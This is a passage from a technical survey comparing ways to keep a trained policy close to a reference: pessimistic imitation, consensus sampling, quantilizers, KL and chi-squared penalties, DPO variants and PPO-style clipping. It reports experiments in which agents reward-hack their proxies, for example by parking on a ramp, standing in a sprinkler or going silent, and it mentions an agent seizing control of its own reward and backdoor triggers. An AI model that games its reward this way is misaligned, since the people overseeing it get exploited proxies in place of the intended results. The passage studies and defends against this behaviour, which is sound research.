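The result is also worrying only if getting nearly maximal proxy reward is dangerous. If the agent has no way to take control of its own reward, or cannot find one, π* may be harmless.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed the pessimistic imitator for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They wanted it to learn while acting, in a world that never resets after a mistake, without making disasters much more likely.

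At each step, the pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the person by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the kept models assign different probabilities. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to choose the action.

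Suppose that two models remain and have equal weight.

| | A | B | X | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Bayesian average | 65% | 30% | 5% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 30% | 0 | 10% |

The Bayesian imitator does X 5% of the time because one model gives X a nonzero probability, while the pessimistic imitator never does X on its own because the other model gives it zero probability.

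If the true model of the person is among those that remain, the minimum for each action can't exceed the person's own probability. Multiplying over steps, the pessimistic imitator gives every sequence of actions at most the probability that the person gives it. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every sequence

π/π_person ≤ π/π_pessimistic

Any limit on the policy's ratio to the imitator therefore also limits its ratio to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove this for KL, showing that a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is within b nats of the person. The same inequality extends to density-ratio caps and chi-squared limits. In terms of the triangle inequality, the step from the imitator to the person adds nothing to the bound, because the imitator's ratio to the person is never above 1. An action that the person never takes has zero probability under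 the imitator, so each of these constraints requires the policy to give it zero probability too.

The true model stays among the remaining ones at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance that it is ever dropped is at most 0.1%. This assumes that the imitator's collection of models contains an exact model of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice for estimating w, which designers need in order to choose α.

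The optimized policy must also be able to ask for help. If the minimums add up to 90% at each step, a policy that always acts on its own has a KL divergence of at least −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per step. Over 100 steps, the total is at least 10.5 nats, and some density ratio must be at least about 38,000. A policy whose density ratio is capped at 100 therefore could not always act on its own for all 100 steps.

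The imitator asks for help less often as it gains experience. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected value. They also simulated an imitator that learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and considered about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

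Their formal bound is far too loose to predict this. If every model starts with the same weight, the bound on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10^50, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. A related theorem limits how often the imitator and the person together cause an event that would be unlikely if the person acted alone. It contains the same constant, so here it is informative only for events with a probability below roughly e^(−6 × 10^19).

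### Why the pessimistic imitator is hard to build

Finding the minimum requires the posterior weights of a very large collection of models. Restricting the collection to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but still leaves far too many models to check. Cohen and colleagues describe efficient approximation of the method as an open question, and they have not tested it as a reference for a language model.

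One possible approximation is to train several neural networks and take the minimum of their predictions. This helps only where the networks disagree. If five networks learn from the same recordings and each gives X a probability of 1 in 10,000, the minimum is still 1 in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis about the person.

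Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a practical method based on a similar idea. It takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. The method picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities)

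After R rejections, the method stops and returns nothing. If k is 3, s is 2, and the models give a harmless output probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, the method accepts it 90% of the time. If only one model ever produces X, the two lowest probabilities are zero, so the method always rejects X.

For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average probability under the s safest models. With R = 100, this bound is like a density-ratio cap of 100 relative to that average. The method also protects against a hidden trigger planted in one model, since an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. It gives much less protection against a prompt that makes every model produce unsafe outputs, or a mistake that all the models learned from the same data.

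However, the method often returns nothing when the models' outputs overlap little. Kalai and colleagues warn that small differences in training may leave even harmless language models with very little overlap.

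## Controlled experiments that compare the constraints

The proofs establish the worst outcome that each constraint permits. Experiments can show what training actually does under a constraint, which may be much milder, and how much useful improvement the constraint allows. Many of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use simulated tasks or language models that are very small by current standards, so their designs now matter more than their exact scores.

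### Quantilizers in three altered games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with an imitator that copies human players and a reinforcement learning agent that maximizes the proxy reward without constraint. Quantilizers lie between these two extremes. Carey altered three standard test tasks so that the proxy would mislead an agent.

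- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly. The proxy is how far to the right the car is at each step, so an agent can score well by staying on the right-hand hill and never finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling. The proxy is how far it leans forward, and an agent that maximizes it leans until it falls over.
- In the Atari game Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The proxy is the ordinary game score, which trapping the ball increases.

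People supplied 901 recorded games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey ranked the games by proxy reward and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction q.

The reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy reward but low true reward on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them every time. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's summary that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore overstates these results.

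The quantilizer's disappointing result on Video Pinball differs from what theory suggested, since this is the only one of the three tasks where it has a guarantee. The guarantee holds because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward relative to the proxy. A shortage of data may explain the result. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games gives the quantilizer only about four games to learn from, compared with 38 for Hopper.

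The trained quantilizers also did not enforce a density-ratio cap. A network that imitates the best games only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, and the Hopper networks departed from it by design. The players could push each joint one way, push it the other way or leave it alone, but the network applied the average of its predictions, which is usually a push that no player ever made. Its density ratio relative to the players therefore has no limit. This makes the experiment better evidence about imitating the best human examples than about capping how far a policy can move from them.

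### Six penalties on five tasks

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested KL and chi-squared penalties against each other, applying each in up to three ways. An action-level penalty, as in RLHF, compares the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to actions in each state the agent reaches. The other two penalties compare occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states, or of state-action pairs, that each policy visits over an episode.

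This distinction matters because small changes in individual actions can add up. If an insulin controller gives slightly too little insulin at each step, its actions can stay close to the reference policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper's theory gives a reason to prefer chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, because constraining it limits how much of a gain in the proxy reward can be false when the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy.

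The five tasks each have a proxy that an agent can exploit:

- **Traffic control.** The agent drives a few cars among human drivers where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward is for short commutes and the proxy is average speed. An agent can raise the average by parking on the ramp, so that highway traffic never slows down for merging cars.
- **Pandemic mitigation.** The agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
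- **Glucose monitoring.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **RLHF.** A language model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

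In the first three tasks, the reference imitates, respectively, a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown policies, and a conventional insulin controller. The gridworld reference learned from the true reward but takes a random action 10% of the time.

The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five random seeds, at the coefficient that Laidlaw and colleagues selected for each penalty. Higher is better. In RLHF, an answer to a prompt is a single action, so action-level and occupancy penalties are the same.

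| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
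| KL, states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

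Without a penalty, every agent ended far below its reference. Almost any penalty prevented that, provided the coefficient was large enough.

#### Actions against occupancy measures

The action-level penalties did not improve on the reference in two tasks. In glucose monitoring, both medians are slightly below the reference. In pandemic mitigation, chi-squared is slightly below it and KL is above it by 0.06, which is no more than the spread between seeds. The penalties on state-action occupancy measures did much better on glucose, where chi-squared achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward and KL achieved 81%. In traffic control, the action-level penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalties, so the advantage of occupancy measures depends on the task.

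The best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement in pandemic mitigation. Keeping a policy near an imperfect reference prevents the worst exploitation of the proxy, but it can also rule out most of what a better policy would do.

#### Chi-squared against KL

Chi-squared's advantage is smaller and less consistent. The best version of chi-squared beats the best version of KL by a wide margin in the gridworld and by a modest one in traffic and glucose. In RLHF it leads by 0.13, which is less than half the standard deviation of the KL runs. In pandemic mitigation KL does best, though its lead is also within the spread of the runs.

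The table somewhat overstates the gridworld gap. It reports the two KL occupancy penalties at a coefficient of 0.8, but the full results in the appendix show that they scored higher at 0.08, with 7.62 and 7.32. Chi-squared still leads by about 1.5. It also scores higher than the agent trained on the true reward, so that agent's score is not a reliable upper limit. A penalty that pulls an agent towards a good reference may help it learn, as well as preventing it from exploiting the proxy.

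The median score can be good even when some runs fail completely. In traffic control, the KL penalty on states has a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, which is almost exactly the spread that would result if one run in five ended near the unpenalized score. Chi-squared can also fail this way. When Laidlaw and colleagues halved the best coefficient for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions in traffic, the median fell only from −1.15 to −1.35, but the spread became about what two failed runs in five would produce. For a developer who will deploy a single trained policy, a 20% or 40% chance of such a failure matters far more than a small difference between medians.

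Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficients by looking at the true reward, which a developer using these methods could not do.

#### What the discriminator leaves out

The density ratio between two occupancy measures cannot be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They also limit how much the penalty can change the reward at each step, because training crashed without a limit.

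Once a behaviour reaches that limit, making it even more common relative to the reference adds no further penalty per step, so the rapid growth that distinguishes chi-squared from KL stops there. The limit was tight only in pandemic mitigation, where it was 0.1, a little more than one standard deviation of the proxy reward. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the true reward on any of the four tasks, but that reward is an average, and the limit matters most for behaviour too rare to affect an average.

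### The language-model result in more detail

Across five RLHF runs with each penalty, chi-squared and KL differed more in reliability than in quality. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. Models trained with the chi-squared penalty won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons, with a median of 52.8%. With KL, the median was 51.5% and the best run reached 53.8%, but one model exploited the proxy reward and won only 11.9%.

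Chi-squared also worked over a much wider range of coefficients. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine coefficients for each penalty. Chi-squared beat the reference at five of them, spanning a factor of 100, while KL beat it at only two, which differed by a factor of about three. A developer who has to guess the coefficient would therefore be much more likely to choose a good one with chi-squared. This wider range is stronger evidence for chi-squared than the difference in the best scores.

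There is some doubt about which KL penalty the experiment tested, however. Standard RLHF subtracts a multiple of log w from the reward, where w is the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues instead add this term to the training loss for each sampled response:

λ · (log w + 1/w − 1)

The penalty's average over the policy's own samples is λ times the usual KL divergence, but training follows the penalty's gradient, which doesn't average to the gradient of that divergence. On samples from the current policy, the gradient of log w averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, and the gradient of 1/w averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Unless the code corrects for this, the penalty acts like KL in the opposite direction, which barely restrains rare outputs.

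The chi-squared version of the loss, λ · (w + 1/w − 2), has less of this problem. Its gradient averages to half the gradient of chi-squared plus the same opposite-direction KL term. The experiment may therefore have compared chi-squared with a baseline that is easier to beat than the KL penalty developers normally use.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reused the same five tasks. Their method assumes that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains the policy to do well under the worst reward function with that correlation. The objective still penalizes chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, but first subtracts the squared gain in proxy reward from that divergence.

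The new policies had the best worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random reward functions for each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The random rewards are the more informative test because the method was trained for the worst case.

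Agents trained with the earlier method, the chi-squared occupancy penalty, still spent some time in states that the discriminator identified as never visited by the reference policy. An exact penalty would have forbidden this, because the true chi-squared divergence of such a policy is infinite. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to too few discriminator updates, and more thorough training of the discriminator greatly reduced the time spent in those states. They found no such states in pandemic mitigation or glucose monitoring, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

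The guarantees for chi-squared therefore may not hold for a penalty that relies on an estimated density ratio. This matters less for a language model answering one prompt, because a developer can compute the ratio exactly.

When Liu and colleagues calculated worst-case rewards, they left out trajectories that entered these unfamiliar states and reported the time spent there separately. They had to do this to get a finite number, because the worst-case reward in these states has no lower limit. But the trajectories they left out are the ones most likely to contain a rare catastrophe.

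### Chi-squared preference optimization on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on preference data from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method's summary beat a baseline summary, for a mild setting and an aggressive one. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

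| Setting | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, one epoch | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| β = 0.005, four epochs | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With mild optimization, DPO and χPO performed about equally well, and the 0.7-point gap between them could easily be noise in an experiment of this size. With aggressive optimization, DPO's performance collapsed, while χPO lost only about five points.

The second row uses the same β for DPO and χPO, but this does not keep the two policies equally close to the reference. In the earlier example of two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, lowering β to 0.005 raises the better output's density ratio to almost 10^87 under DPO but only to 196 under χPO. The row therefore compares extreme optimization with moderate optimization, and cannot show whether DPO would do as well as χPO with a larger β that kept it as close to the reference.

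It does show that χPO is harmed much less by a badly chosen β and by training for too long. The RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues provides similar evidence with a different training method.

### A larger test of χPO

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests χPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The paper's own method, PEPO, splits the preference data into several parts and trains a separate model on each. Roughly, it then gives each output the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The imitator that asks for help uses the same pessimistic idea. An exact version of PEPO uses rejection sampling, but the main experiments use a faster token-by-token version.

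The third method is DPO with an added term that rewards the policy for keeping ordinary outputs likely, the remedy Huang and colleagues had criticized. The table gives each method's best-epoch win rate against the initial model.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

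χPO was far better than DPO with the added term on Mistral and about equal to it on Llama. PEPO beat χPO by 5.4 and 4.4 points. These ± values are about what one would expect from sampling error over the 805 prompts in the benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs, which the earlier experiments suggest can be large.

The training data put χPO at a disadvantage, because its guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the outputs being compared. Here they came from various other language models, including GPT-4. The paper reports that the gap narrows when the reference policy generates the data. But developers often train on outputs from other models, so χPO's weaker result is relevant in practice.

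The table compares methods at their best epochs, so it doesn't show whether they overoptimize later. The paper shows this separately for plain DPO, whose win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply in every model tested. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out data was lowest did not solve the problem, because the win rate peaked at a different point. PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level when it used enough models, which meant three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Using more than two made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each one then learned from less data.

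*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) also changes DPO's KL penalty, replacing w log w with a nonconvex function. Its experiments train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR data. The paper reports that its method, SquaredPO, resists overoptimization better than DPO and is less prone to lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected outputs. SquaredPO also performs competitively on standard benchmarks. Together with the PEPO results, this suggests that several different changes can reduce overoptimization in DPO, not only a chi-squared penalty.

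### A KL budget for a whole conversation

Cohen and colleagues gave a policy a fixed KL budget for an entire conversation. The language model Mixtral played both a teacher and the student it was talking to. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and Mixtral's ordinary behaviour was the reference for the KL budget.

With budgets of 10 and 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Its conversations were worse than the reference's in about 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and about 89% at 20 nats.

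The teacher's silence is a useful demonstration because it is a very simple strategy, and the paper's theorem predicts that simple strategies require little KL divergence. If the teacher with the 10-nat budget was silent in nearly every conversation, the earlier limits imply that the reference is silent in at least about one conversation in 22,000. If the reference were silent that rarely, a density-ratio cap of 100 would have kept the teacher silent in less than half a percent of conversations.

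Cohen and colleagues tested only KL budgets, so the experiment can't show that another constraint would have produced a better teacher. A silent teacher is also useless rather than dangerous. The experiment does show that a budget of 10 nats for the whole conversation, which sounds strict, allowed training to replace the reference's behaviour almost completely.

### Reward tails and support constraints

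Kwa and colleagues tested reward models instead of trained policies. Their theorem that KL regularization can fail even as the divergence approaches zero requires heavy-tailed errors, so they examined how quickly very high scores become rare. Random text almost never gets an extreme score, so they adapted a search method to find high-scoring token sequences. Both reward models looked light-tailed.

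This makes the most extreme failure of KL less likely for those two models. It provides little evidence about other models, and no finite set of scores can determine the shape of a tail beyond the highest score in the set.

Support constraints also have some experimental backing. Dai and colleagues report that their behaviour-supported method prevented overoptimization better than the methods they compared it with, and found better policies within the supported region. However, their method also includes a KL penalty and a modified reward model, so it is unclear how much the support constraint itself contributed.

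### Divergences in reasoning training

Some newer comparisons come from training language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) is mainly about keeping a model's solutions varied. It measures variety by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that always tries the same approach may do well on a single attempt but gains little from further ones.

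In the experiments with a Llama model, the standard algorithms GRPO and DAPO, run without a divergence penalty, lost much of their Pass@k on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. The usual KL penalty preserved Pass@k on the training task, but on other tasks it reduced Pass@k more than using no penalty did. With a coefficient above 0.02, the KL-penalized model also learned less well than DAPO, so the comparison uses 0.01. Penalties based on KL(π_ref‖π) and on the Jensen–Shannon divergence did well across tasks. In a family of divergences between the two directions of KL, Pass@k rose as the penalty moved closer to KL(π_ref‖π).

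*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions of KL on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Unlike the previous study, it finds that the usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), works better. The suggested explanation is that KL(π_ref‖π) keeps the outputs more varied than is useful for mathematics. The two results are compatible because the previous study rewards variety.

Neither result supports choosing these divergences for safety, because the penalties that best preserved Pass@k are among the worst at keeping a rare output rare, as the earlier example with one mistaken reward showed. A developer who chose a divergence by its Pass@k could weaken protection against rare harmful outputs without noticing it in the scores.

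### Did anyone measure a rare harmful output?

These experiments measured average reward, win rates or variety, which are all insensitive to rare events. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an output whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand changes the average reward by at most 0.001. None of the experiments compared how much training under each constraint changed the probability of a specific rare and harmful output.

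The usual test sets are also too small to reliably detect rare outputs. With one answer to each of 805 prompts, an output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 45% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.4%.

Two studies came close to comparing how well the constraints limit rare harmful outputs. Liu and colleagues measured how much time agents spent in states that the reference never visits. This gives the probability of leaving the reference's support, but leaving it is not necessarily harmful. In a copyright experiment, Vyas and colleagues tracked two particular unwanted images from an image generator before and after a density-ratio cap. The generator had often produced those images before the cap, so they were not rare, and the experiment did not include KL or chi-squared.

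A direct test could use an output that the reference produces about once in a thousand tries, rather than once in a million, and give it a falsely high proxy reward. With budgets matched to a top-1% quantilizer, the proved limits on the output's probability after training are 75% under KL, 32% under chi-squared and 10% under a density-ratio cap. About 10,000 samples from the reference would establish the starting rate to within roughly a third, and a few hundred from each trained policy would be enough to distinguish the three limits. If the probability stays far below the limits after training, measuring it would take more samples, but the result would show that the worst-case proofs poorly predict what training does.

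## What current language-model training limits in practice

The proofs and most of the experiments so far compare the optimized policy with a fixed reference. In 2025 and 2026, reinforcement learning on language models mostly limited the distance between the current policy and the slightly older version that generated the latest batch of training samples. Several developers have dropped the limit on distance from a fixed reference.

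### How clipping works

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a policy in rounds. So does group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that is common in training on reasoning. One round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The frozen copy that wrote them is the sampling policy, μ.
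2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score for the prompt from each response's score. The result is the response's advantage, A, which applies to every token in it.
4. In several small gradient steps, the algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated policy becomes the next sampling policy, and the algorithm discards the old batch.

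Clipping acts in step 4. For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under μ, given the text so far. The algorithm maximizes the sum over tokens of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A )

where clip moves ρ to the nearest value in the range. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use 0.2 for ε_low and 0.28 for ε_high in their main GRPO baseline for stability. With these values, raising a token with positive advantage stops improving the objective once ρ passes 1.28, and lowering a token with negative advantage stops improving it once ρ falls below 0.8.

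Clipping therefore works like a mask that sets some tokens' gradients to zero. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that the mask removes an update only if the token's ratio is already outside the range and the update would push it further out. A token with negative advantage and a ratio of 1.5 keeps its gradient, because lowering its probability moves it back towards its value under μ.

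Clipping does not cap the density ratio. The gradient keeps its full strength up to the edge of the clipping range, so one step can carry a ratio well past it. All tokens share the same network, so a step that raises one token's probability can also raise that of another token whose own gradient is zero, and nothing then pulls it back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a well-defined divergence limit. Clipping also does almost nothing on the first gradient step of a round, because the current policy and the sampling policy are still the same apart from numerical error.

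### Small updates add up

Even if clipping enforced its range exactly, the range would move with the policy. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million under the original policy, and each round raises it by the full factor of 1.28.

| Rounds | Probability of the token | Density ratio to the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.014% | 139 |
| 40 | 1.9% | 19,400 |
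| 54 | 62% | 616,000 |

Each round moves the policy at most 0.04 nats from the previous round's policy, but after 54 rounds its KL divergence from the original is 7.8 nats. A density-ratio cap of 100 relative to the original would have stopped the increase after 18 rounds. The training runs that Yao and colleagues describe last between 110 and 3,000 steps. In real training, the probability of a low-probability token would probably grow more slowly at first, because the policy rarely samples the token and can learn to favour it only from similar ones. But the ratios of successive tokens multiply, so the probability of a whole response can change faster than that of any single token.

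Clipping is used to keep training stable. The algorithm uses samples from μ to estimate how a change to the policy would affect the reward, and the estimate is reliable only while the policy stays close to μ. A penalty on distance from a fixed, trusted reference is used for safety, because it preserves behaviour that developers already consider acceptable. A limit relative to μ isn't tied to that behaviour, so if the policy has learned to behave badly, the limit slows the correction as much as it slowed the original change.

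Qi and colleagues prove a bound that makes the stability argument precise. For responses of at most T tokens, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus

2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

where ξ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions at any point. With 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and D = 0.15, this subtracts about 45,000 from an improvement that can never exceed 2. D would have to be about 0.0002 for the subtraction to fall to 0.1. (A second version of the bound uses average total variation and grows more slowly with length.) The theory is a good reason to keep updates small, but it doesn't certify the thresholds that people use.

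### Why rare tokens make ratios volatile

Developers usually generate samples with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two give slightly different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. If the probabilities differ by 0.0001 on a token with a probability of one half, their ratio is 1.0002. The same difference on a token with a probability of 0.0001 can make the ratio 2. Low-probability tokens come up often in long responses. In samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 1% or less.

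Averaged over tokens sampled from μ, |ρ − 1| equals twice the total variation, so PPO in effect tests a one-sample estimate of twice the total variation. The variance of that estimate is the chi-squared divergence minus four times the square of the total variation. Chi-squared is large when rare tokens have become much more likely, so constraining it limits these increases well, but a large chi-squared also makes a single ratio a noisy measurement.

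The probability ratio can also be a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a ratio of 100 but shifts only about 1 percentage point of probability. Lowering a token's probability from 99% to 80% shifts 19 percentage points, but the ratio is about 0.81, which is within the clipping range.

Qi and colleagues present evidence that large drops in the probability of high-probability tokens cause most of the instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. Without any limit, training eventually collapsed. They prevented the collapse by blocking only updates that would further lower the probability of a penalized token after it had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5% of updates. In a separate experiment, removing the clipping limits for tokens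 with a probability below 0.1 sped up learning. Many of the tokens that clipping had blocked were numbers or words such as "Wait" and "Since", which are useful in reasoning.

A researcher who wants stable and fast training has good reasons to prefer total variation, although it gives the weakest guarantee against rare outputs becoming more likely. That increase is the safety concern, while the instability comes from common tokens becoming less likely.

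### Redesigning the limit on each update

#### DPPO

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), proposed by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's mask but changes when it applies. DPPO blocks an outward update when the divergence between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold, typically 0.15 for total variation or 0.05 for KL. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version merges all tokens except the sampled one into one category. Total variation then equals the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

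On competition mathematics with several Qwen3 models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher, without the collapses that affected some other methods. DPPO's divergence test has to use the probabilities from the software that generated the samples. When Qi and colleagues used recomputed probabilities instead, training collapsed.

DPPO also shows that limiting each update does little to prevent overoptimization. In an experiment with a learned reward model, the reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but later checkpoints did worse than the step-150 checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and report results for the step-150 checkpoint, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO.

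#### Criticism of the mask

In June 2026, Yao and colleagues objected that DPPO's mask switches a gradient off abruptly and never pulls a token back once it is outside the limit. Their alternative, DRPO, multiplies each outward update by

1 − |π − μ| / δ

where π and μ are the sampled token's probabilities under the two policies. The update shrinks as the token approaches the limit δ and reverses beyond it. Across six training settings, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods. A version that applied the correction only outside DPPO's limit did about as well, which supports the objection. In one low-precision setting, however, DPPO with a retuned threshold performed about as well as DRPO.

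The reported value of δ is 12.5 in most experiments, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so the update would never reverse under the formula as written. The 12.5 may instead be the penalty's coefficient, which would make the limit a few percentage points.

Simple policy optimization (SPO), one of the methods that DRPO beat, in effect applies a chi-squared penalty relative to the sampling policy, weighted by the size of the advantage. Its correction grows without limit on rare tokens, and SPO often collapsed in low-precision training. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses relative to a fixed reference is a different use, but applying that penalty token by token may introduce the same noise.

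*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the criticism that a change to an early token affects everything written after it. Its method, CPPO, sets tighter thresholds for early tokens than for late ones, and tightens them further when the preceding text has drifted.

#### BandPO

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps clipping but calculates a different range for each token. It limits an f-divergence between the next-token distributions and finds the highest and lowest ratios that any distribution within the limit could give the token. The distributions that reach these extremes keep all other tokens in their original proportions, so this is the same two-group calculation that gave the earlier limits on a rare event. Ordinary clipping at 0.2 lets a token with a probability of 8% rise by only 1.6 percentage points, and BandPO gives such tokens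 a wider range.

The ranges are looser than the divergence limit they come from, because several tokens can reach the edges of their ranges at once. In mathematics tests with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO consistently outperformed GRPO with either fixed range and kept the policy's outputs more varied.

#### Bounded ratio reinforcement learning

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the ratio limit exact. It looks for the best update that keeps the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, whether or not the action was sampled. In simple cases, the solution multiplies the probability of every action with above-median value by 1 + ε and that of every other action by 1 − ε. With ten equally likely actions and ε = 0.2, the best five rise from 10% to 12% each and the rest fall to 8%. This is similar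 to applying a quantilizer to the previous policy, except that it never removes an action.

This exact update provably never lowers the expected reward. A neural network can only approximate it, so the cap applies to the target, not the trained policy. Unlike PPO, the training method pulls ratios back after they overshoot. It generally matched or beat PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and a version for language models generally matched or beat GRPO on mathematics.

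#### How far each rule lets a token move

The table compares where each rule stops encouraging further movement within one round. The KL entries use KL(μ‖π), the direction that barely restrains rare outputs.

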